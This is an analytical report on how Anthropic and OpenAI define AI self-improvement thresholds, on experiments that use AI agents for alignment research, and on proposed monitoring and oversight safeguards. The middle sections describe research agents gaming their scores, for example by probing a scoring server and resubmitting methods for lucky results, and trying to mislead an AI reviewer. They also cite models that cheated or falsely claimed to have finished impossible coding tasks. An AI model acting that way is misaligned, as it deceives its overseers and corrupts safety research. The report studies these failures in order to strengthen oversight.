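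### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

In August, Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

In the February version of its policy, Anthropic had described the threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. METR found almost exactly this in Anthropic's benchmark results, though with different baseline years.

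The current wording sets a higher bar. It requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and also at twice the rate it would now expect without such help. The second comparison makes a surprisingly large difference. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, other causes would have raised the rate to 1.2 times the old one without AI. The ratio is then

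2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

which falls short of 2. With the same 80 percent share, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before the ratio came to 2. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 3, so its evidence doesn't rule this out.

Anthropic may not intend this strict reading. The policy includes a separate test of whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, which would be largely unnecessary if the company had already removed every other cause from the comparison. On a looser reading, METR's central estimate is right at the threshold. Careful readers could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

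Anthropic deserves some credit for conceding in its July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also had respectable reasons for its changes. More staff or chips can speed up progress, and a threshold for automation should not count that. Still, Anthropic can rewrite the threshold it has to obey, and it did so twice in the five months after introducing it.

### OpenAI's two levels

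OpenAI's threshold for "High" self-improvement is a model that helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. At that threshold, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls, which mainly make the model harder to steal or for insiders to misuse. When Anthropic narrowed its own security standard in 2025, it reasoned that the main danger from automated AI research is sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally doesn't depend on theft. If Anthropic is right, a lab could fully meet OpenAI's requirement and still do little about the main danger.

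Another part of the framework partly fills the gap. If a model is High in any category, OpenAI's planned response to growing autonomy includes a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI lists such safeguards as a direct requirement before large-scale internal use for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement, even though that is the category in which a model has the most influence on later models.

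GPT-6 Astra did not reach High when OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026. The company ran five kinds of test. In one, Astra had to find bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix in OpenAI's own research experiments. It solved 78 percent of 41 tasks, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Other tests involved speeding up code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model quickly, and improving an existing model within five hours. OpenAI cautioned that success at small-scale training doesn't show that a model can design and run training at the frontier.

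These tests measure the threshold only indirectly, because OpenAI defines High by a model's impact on its researchers and the tests are a set of separate tasks. On September 8, five days after the release, OpenAI reported that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. The two announcements don't contradict each other, since a research intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI was already collecting data on how its researchers work, which would be better evidence of impact than a debugging test.

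By November the answer had changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, is rated High, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is not. The new rating may have changed little in practice, because OpenAI also rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and both ratings already require the same security controls as a High self-improvement rating.

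### What "Critical" would mean

The Critical level is much stricter, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would allow development to resume once OpenAI had written those measures down, but the framework elsewhere requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

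OpenAI has already shown how it interprets this clause by applying the same wording to cybersecurity. After it determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached Critical in that category, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model 27 days later. The determination caused delays and a costly rebuilding of OpenAI's systems, but not the complete stop that many readers of the framework would have expected.

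That may have been the right decision. A company can contain a model that is good at hacking by isolating it, and OpenAI did a lot of work to isolate Astra. The equivalent safeguard for a model that can do all of the research is less clear. Isolation would not help much if the danger lay in the training methods, code and data that the model produced for its successor, because the company would take those out of isolation to train the successor.

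OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, it still described the revision as future work, though Axios reported that it was under way. Meanwhile, outside the framework, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would suit automated research much better than a check at release, because it applies while the successor is still in training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and offers the details as initial guidelines.

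The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three criticisms of the Critical threshold. It comes too late, OpenAI certifies itself, and nobody can measure it properly. The timing problem is easy to work out. If progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for m months, the company makes

5 × m / 12

years of ordinary progress before the condition is met. With four months that is about 20 months of progress, and with seven it is nearly three years, the figure the post gives. OpenAI does not define "several months", so nobody outside can say which is right. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, could trigger the halt sooner, but a lab might find it equally hard to agree on what counts as superhuman.

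The complaint about self-certification is also valid. The post points out that in the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. For GPT-6 Astra, outside groups tested biological and cyber abilities, but OpenAI ran all the self-improvement tests itself.

The post proposes a simpler rule. OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This threshold would be clearer, and models would reach it earlier. But it only helps if someone can build the test. METR already struggles to find tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on the best models' abilities, and it would need many tasks of about two months, each with a reliable estimate of how long people take.

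### When rivals don't stop

All three companies allow themselves to adjust their commitments in response to competitors. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated framework divided safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing it voluntarily. Google DeepMind has said that how far it adopts its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

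OpenAI's conditions are fairly strict as written, but their weakness is that a company under pressure judges whether lowering its own standards would increase the risk. If two labs each promised only to stay slightly safer than the other, both could also lower their standards step by step without breaking their promises.

Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to delay development in two situations once a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

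Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several labs are close together and at least one of them is unable or unwilling to prove that its models are safe. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that everyone else was being careful, so it would not be obliged to delay. It would still have to publish its reasoning. If its case for going ahead relied heavily on what competitors were doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, would both have to approve the report.

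### Is a weaker promise a more honest one?

Critics see Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge as proof that it was never worth much. The company kept it while stopping was a distant possibility and withdrew it as its models approached the relevant abilities. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it binds a company when continuing looks attractive, so it loses most of its value if the company can withdraw it then.

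Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the change. He argues that a company should not make promises it would probably break, and that it does more good by stating plainly what it will do and where it falls short. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, agrees in part. A hard rule also gives a company a reason to decide that the rule doesn't apply yet, which makes the case for the change stronger than critics usually allow. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would mean stopping alone, everyone who judges the evidence has an interest in finding that it hasn't. Anthropic's February decision on Opus 4.6 rested on a subjective judgement that such an interest could influence.

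Anthropic's small failures under the stricter policy also give the defenders some support, because they show how quickly a precise promise can go out of date. In 2024 the company reviewed the policy's first year and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It had also failed to design one set of tests to show a required safety margin, because nobody knew how to measure that margin with confidence.

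But the argument from honesty only supports replacing promises that a company can't keep, and it isn't obvious that this was one. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and still released a leading model in September. A year-long pause would be harder to sustain, but Anthropic could have retained a smaller unconditional promise, such as a fixed pause for outside review once a model crossed the threshold.

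Anthropic's most binding promises are about procedure. The company must publish its reports on schedule, show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and pay for an outside check of its compliance about once a year. An outsider or an employee could tell whether it had done these things, but it would be hard to show that it had broken a promise about risk, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

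Outside reviewers see the report only after the two executives have approved it and sent it to the board and the trust. They receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. The policy automatically requires a full review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information important for judging the risk. The trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of a report. METR's reviews this year went beyond the automatic requirement, and Anthropic says it hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

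California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it. But Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies only the relevant parts of its approach to the legal requirements. Under the law, a developer can face penalties for ignoring its current framework, but it can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

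### A line that people see only afterwards

Even a company that intended to keep its promise would have trouble knowing when to act. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on a year of faster progress and took eleven weeks, yet the range of plausible answers still ran from well below a doubling to well above it. Nobody can tell from that evidence whether progress has doubled.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though they might have crossed it. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it has been. The company can now wait when the evidence is uncertain, whereas before it would have needed stronger safeguards. This change has attracted less attention than the dropped pledge, but it may matter more for automated research, because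 the evidence is likely to stay uncertain until well after a threshold has been crossed.

A late threshold would be tolerable if the safeguards were already in place. Anthropic's plan to log and search all its development work would be useful long before any doubling, and the company can start on it at any time. OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Each company has also acted at least once without conclusive evidence. OpenAI restricted Astra when it had only preliminary evidence about the model's cyber abilities, and Anthropic began writing sabotage reports when it could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed its old threshold.

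The companies could have chosen differently in both cases, and delays matter more as research speeds up. If the pace of progress has doubled, a risk report that comes out every six months covers what used to be a year of development. At the fivefold rate in OpenAI's definition, six months would cover two and a half years of development, and the 30 days that Anthropic gives its outside reviewers would cover five months of work on the next model at the old pace.

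## Can AI systems do the safety work as well?

If faster research leaves less time for safety, a lab can try to speed up the safety work too. AI systems that find better ways to train capable models may also be able to do alignment research, and safeguards could then improve as fast as the models do. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and gives this as one of its reasons for building one. According to Pachocki, the company could make its models better at mathematics research but considers it more urgent to automate research on AI and alignment.

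The plan dates from before any model could carry it out. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike, who co-led a new OpenAI team that hoped to build a human-level automated alignment researcher and had a four-year deadline. Leike, who later moved to Anthropic, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. If that is true, a few people could get a lot of good research out of AI systems by checking the systems' work.

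OpenAI has no safe way yet to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and says it can't assume that safety work will keep pace. Pachocki wants to combine automated alignment research with slower development, because no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki also notes that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. If good alignment research is hard to measure, it may be one of the last things AI systems learn to do well.

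### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task being supervised. A small version of this problem is getting a weak model to teach a stronger one. In an April 2026 Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this smaller problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the stronger one had four billion. In the main task, the stronger model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

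A student that learns from a weak teacher may copy the teacher's mistakes, while one that trains on the correct answers should do about as well as it can. The score shows where a method falls between these two:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on the correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, a method that brought the student to 75 percent would score 0.75, because it closed 15 points of the 20-point gap.

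Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the result would matter even if people could have done as well with more time, because a lab can easily buy another 800 hours of agent time but can't easily hire more alignment researchers.

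Anthropic described setting the direction as the only meaningful role people played. The researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded idea to start from. Without these ideas, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers, and ended with a lower score. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick test before committing to an idea.

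The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They did not have the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions to a server and see the score. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the right answer. Others trained the same model with many different random settings and kept whichever result happened to score best. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent found that the most common answer was often correct, so it didn't need the weak teacher. The researchers tried to close these loopholes, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

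The researchers used the chatbot task for the main result because it was harder to cheat on. But they concede that unlimited submissions made the final test more like a practice test, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out what Sonnet 4 already knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. There is no evidence yet that the agents' ideas work at full scale, though one failed attempt with one method doesn't rule it out.

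A better method also wouldn't remove the need for correct answers, which the researchers used to calculate the score. The experiment imitates a situation where people supervise a model more capable than themselves, and in that situation nobody has the correct answers. Agents could still find a method on small models for people to use on more capable ones, but people would have to trust that it keeps working where they can no longer measure it.

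### Repairing known failures

In August 2026, Anthropic tried the approach on ten faults for which good tests already exist, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five tests.

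The score was a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on every test. If a method closed shares c₁, c₂ and c₃ of the gap to a perfect result on three tests, it scored

(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, rather than the 60 percent it would get from an ordinary average.

The share of the gap that the agents closed ranged from 26 percent for flattery to 96 percent for reward hacking. For every fault, a model trained with their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one test to work on, their methods did not generalise, so people contributed an important part of the success by choosing several different tests.

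The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20 percent. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because it sets their best method from each run against an average human proposal. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method for deception did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, though the agents picked the best of about 150 attempts and the people had only one. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, so a lab might still reasonably let agents search for methods.

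Starting the agents from a human idea improved their results in the April experiment but not in the August one. The August agents all began with the same survey of earlier research, which may have given them enough ideas.

In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but the reviewer and the monitor that looked for cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

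The project's best-known result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment score, also calls for some caution. In the main experiments, an automated audit called Petri served as an independent check. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65 percent may partly reflect how well the training suited that audit. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index. A lab would likewise need a model to train a more capable successor, but the gap in ability may eventually be much larger.

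Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title with "well-characterized" instead of "reliably" fits the evidence better.

### A loop with a fixed acceptance test

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities that repeats such repairs in rounds. In each round, attack programs try to get harmful answers out of a model. An AI agent then proposes ways to train the model against the attacks that worked, tries them on a small scale and refines the best ones.

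A new version replaces the current one only if it passes a fixed test. It must resist attacks better than the current version. It must also stay within a set tolerance of the original model at following instructions and answering harmless requests, because a model that resisted attacks by refusing everything would be useless. If no version passes, the loop stops.

The comparison with the original model prevents slow decline. If each version had only to stay within a tolerance ε of the one before it, the loss after t rounds could reach

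t × ε

If each version is allowed to score up to two points lower than the one before it, five rounds could lower the score by ten points. Comparing every version with the original instead, with the same tolerance, limits the total measured loss to two points, however many rounds there are.

The system improved all four models the researchers tried. It did not use X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, in training, but the attack's average success rate still fell from 86 to 31 percent. The attack succeeded 57 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of four leading models used for comparison. The loop stopped by itself after one to three successful rounds.

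One model, Ministral, lost five points on a test of graduate-level science and three on a test of general knowledge. The acceptance test measured neither, so it did not catch the losses. A fixed test can catch losses only in what its designers thought to measure, and the same would be true of a test for honesty or obedience.

Zheng and colleagues call their system recursive in a limited sense, because the search procedure and the acceptance test never change. The agent that guided the research was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The system's success with such an old model suggests that much of that success came from the procedure people had designed. The system is useful for maintaining a model's defences, but it provides little evidence about what happens when AI systems also choose the tests.

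### Convincing but wrong

All of these agents had a score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) argue that some of the most important alignment work can't be scored reliably, so automating it could produce safety claims that are convincing but badly wrong. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI system is trying to sabotage the research.

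The research has to end in a judgement about how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers can't safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much they can infer about scheming from the results. There is no clear standard for that decision, and people tend to make systematic errors in such decisions. If agents learn from people's judgements, they will learn those errors too.

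People already make these errors without AI, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why automation would make things worse. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents also produce far more research than people can read closely, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

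Current models sometimes present bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 percent of the time. The testers could spot this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but with an open research question they wouldn't know in advance whether it could be answered.

Agents with the same training may also share mistakes, which makes a large body of evidence weaker than it looks. Suppose ten studies look for scheming and find none. Each would always clear a safe model, and would miss a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, and the model was as likely to be scheming as not beforehand, the chance that it is scheming falls to

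1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1 percent

Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how models work. There is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, and in that case the studies would find nothing even if the model were scheming. A scheming model would then pass all ten with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the chance that the model is scheming is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9 percent

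That is about 90 times the first figure, even though no study contains an error of its own. A thousand more studies based on the same assumption would still leave the chance at about 9 percent. Agents are good at producing large numbers of studies, but this doesn't help with the problem and could make people more confident than they should be.

Other sciences correct such mistakes over time, because later experiments fail or a device doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment can't depend on this, since the failure that exposes a mistake might be a catastrophe. That claim is too strong for today's models. The Hugging Face incident did real damage, but OpenAI survived it and changed its monitoring in response. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument is much stronger for models so capable that a lab might not recover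 from a failure.

AI systems could be very useful for safety research and still leave it further behind capabilities research, if they speed up capabilities research more. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for UK AISI's alignment team, says the question is whether labs can automate alignment research as fast as capabilities research. A lab can find out whether a training method makes a model better at coding by trying it, but some claims about alignment have no equally safe test.

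### How good are the replies?

Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, that a lab needs only an AI system that people can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research. That system could then work on aligning a superintelligence. People could still read and understand its work because it would be at their own level. Leike also argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas, and that agents could repeat the most interesting experiments many times to confirm the results.

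This is a good reply as long as the work stays readable. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding their agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports the claim that checking is easier. But they expect that agents working only for a higher score would eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

Repeating experiments is less convincing as a safeguard. It removes random errors, but an agent that has misunderstood what an experiment measures will misunderstand it every time. A reader commenting below the essay points out that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this correction would be weaker if one model did most of the research. The reader adds that judgement is hard to separate from routine work. An agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd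 results to mention.

Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, although its oversight researchers worked on them for much of the year. The essay also says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of the team's time. Many important decisions take little time, though, and choosing the wrong measure in five minutes can waste a month of experiments.

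Another reply is to break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue about a claim until they find a single step on which they disagree, and a person decides which is right. This suits a chain of reasoning in which one false step invalidates the conclusion. A safety assessment is more like the ten studies, where a person could judge every part correctly and still combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't solve this problem. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could check properly. People would then have less to check, but the condensed version could easily keep an assumption that all the original studies shared.

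Having independent models check the work addresses shared errors more directly. A model from another company would be at least partly independent, though research on AI judges suggests that this may help less as models become more capable. The August study didn't use a model from another company to check the work.

Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI systems to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They argue that this is safer than full self-improvement and easier to achieve. Wen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which agents take the well-defined problems and people have more time for the vague ones. This is probably the best use of today's systems, but safety research could then go only as fast as people can do the hardest part of it.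 A lab that adopted this approach would sometimes have to delay its other research so that safety research could keep up.

### Finding failures that nobody has measured

When an AI system reports a new failure, people can check the report by reading the transcript and trying to reproduce the behaviour, but they can't check a report that no failures remain. AI systems can therefore help a great deal with the search for unknown failures, but a lab can't rely on them to decide when to stop searching.

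There is decent evidence that AI systems are good at finding flaws. The April agents found several in a test that experienced researchers had worked hard to make secure. They did it to raise their scores, but a lab could reward agents for reporting such flaws instead.

Repairs work less well on new problems than results on familiar ones might suggest. After the four models were trained with ReSI, attacks from a familiar collection succeeded between 0.35 and 2.6 percent of the time, while X-Teaming attacks succeeded between 17 and 43 percent of the time. The X-Teaming rates were still much lower than before the training.

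Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of tests limits their approach, because agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to predict the next generation's faults, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. The tool seems more promising for now, since people can check whether a test reproduces a fault, while a forecast could miss faults that have no precedent.

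Some faults also take a long time to appear. One machine can run 48 half-hour experiments in a day. If a fault showed up only after an agent had worked for three days, 48 experiments would take that machine 144 days. A lab could use more machines, but it would have to take them from other research. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment might keep improving under these conditions, but more slowly than capabilities.

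### Judging a whole safety case

The most important decision about a successor is whether all the evidence together shows that it is safe enough to use. No AI system had to make that decision in these experiments, so they provide almost no evidence that one could make it well. People find it hard, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed.

An AI system could still help by finding gaps in the argument, because people can check each gap it points out. It is much riskier to let the system write the argument and decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. If the system had also designed most of the experiments, the people reading the argument might have no independent way to judge the evidence.

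Researchers could study this without risking a dangerous release. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the early records of finished research projects that their training data doesn't cover, then comparing the agents' conclusions with what the researchers later found. They also propose having one AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and asking people to find them with help from other systems. If people did poorly, that would be a strong reason not to let AI systems write a real safety case, though doing well wouldn't prove that the same people could judge one.

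Labs would need a very good result, because the plan uses each model to help assess the next. If every assessment had a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

The later assessments might be even less reliable than this, since a dangerous model that got through would help to write the next one.

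## What changes to the safeguards have been proposed?

Some proposals would make it harder for an older model's faults to distort the assessment of its successor by dividing the work among systems and people less likely to share those faults. Others would measure how much people still oversee, reserve certain decisions for people, or slow development until the safeguards are adequate.

### Keep the trainer away from the tests

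Gong and colleagues divide a round of self-improvement into proposing changes, selecting one and building it into the next version. A system that controls all three steps can carry its blind spots through the whole round, so they recommend that each change be independently verified and authorised. A model that wrote training data for its successor then could not write, grade or edit the successor's tests. The lab would also have to track changes to the tests, since a successor's score can rise just because the tests got easier.

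A second copy of the same model would make a poor independent tester. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, therefore propose two monitors. One comes from the same company as the research model and checks every action in advance, since only a model of similar ability could check everything. The other comes from a different company. It must approve any non-routine action, check samples of the rest, and report to an outside review panel instead of the developer.

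Two independent monitors would also let a lab estimate what both had missed. As an invented example, say one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second monitor found half of the faults on the first one's list, so it probably found about half of all the faults there are. The total is then roughly

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The monitors found 50 different faults between them, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. But if they tended to notice the same faults, 29 might appear on both lists. The formula would then estimate a total of about 41, the same as the number of different faults they would have found in that case, and the lab would wrongly conclude that none were left.

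The main drawback is that a competitor's model would read a lab's most valuable research. Ginns and colleagues concede that the company would have to agree to this or be required to by law. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, so it seems unlikely to volunteer.

### Record where everything came from

If a lab discovers that an older model had a fault, it needs to know which data, code and grades that model contributed to later models. Ginns and colleagues propose making the research model send every action through a single gateway, which would be ordinary software rather than an AI model. The gateway would write the log, so the model could not hide an action by leaving it out of its own report. The log would show any later tampering, and a copy would be kept outside the company.

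A lab can use a log to find what could have passed a fault to later models, but not to confirm what did. Gong and colleagues say that the lab also has to test the later models independently. For example, it could train two small models, one with the older model's data and one without, and check whether only the first has the fault. This test takes extra computing power, and a repair could take much more because the lab might have to repeat part of the later models' training.

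Such records will also have gaps. Anthropic still can't trace every line of its code to Claude or to a person, and text from the internet may come from a model that nobody can identify. Even a complete record would not show that a harmless-looking list of numbers carried a preference from one model to another. But it would help a lab decide where to start looking, and the log itself should be fairly easy to keep.

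### Give outsiders real access

Most outside reviews last days or weeks and depend on what the company provides. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics.

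Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of a similar idea with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes an approach in which evaluators test specific claims about a lab's safeguards, such as that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models, or that they would detect a model operating inside the company without authorisation. The first claim would have failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when no monitor was watching the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator could have found this gap without understanding any advanced research, by asking for a list of what the monitors covered.

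Evaluators inside a company still depend on it for access and often for permission to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR had the right to say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. This is a useful minimum because it lets readers see where they have to take METR's word. Salvaggio says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and people who work inside a lab for months may find it even harder to stay detached.

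Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers dispute that reason and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

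### Measure what people still oversee

Outsiders would learn more if companies measured the same things. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Several help estimate the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

The gap can widen even while people do more checking. If a lab made 100 important changes a year and people properly checked 90, the gap would be 10. If AI raised the number of changes to 800 and people properly checked 400, they would be checking more than four times as many, but the gap would grow to 400. A company that reported only the number of checks would appear to have improved.

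Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start by measuring how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems have permission to do. Counting attempts by AI systems to subvert controls takes somewhat more work. A retrospective study of how well oversight worked is the hardest of the oversight metrics to produce, but it may be the most informative because it would reveal errors that got past review. Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up their safety and capabilities teams to see whether safety research is keeping up.

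These metrics are easy to misread one at a time, so Chan and colleagues recommend using them together. They say a simultaneous rise in high-stakes AI decisions and in defects would be a serious concern. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. That would make companies more willing to take part, but the public couldn't tell which lab had the problem.

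Anthropic has started to publish three such measurements, covering how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Ginns and colleagues cite the company's figure that AI now leads 26 percent of its AI research and development. OpenAI has called for independent evaluation and for tracking progress towards recursive self-improvement as a priority, according to *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer. Measurements like Anthropic's would be more useful if the law required companies to publish them, because a company can stop publishing a voluntary figure once it becomes embarrassing.

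### A common limit on training

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants labs to compare their progress by perplexity, the measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. It doesn't depend on how much of the research AI did. Developers would agree on a limit and not train past it until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, and less reliable alignment audits, when the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that point a model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens:

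e^0.69 ≈ 2

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which the Japanese site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A lab can change its loss by altering its training mix or the format of the test. A limit could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

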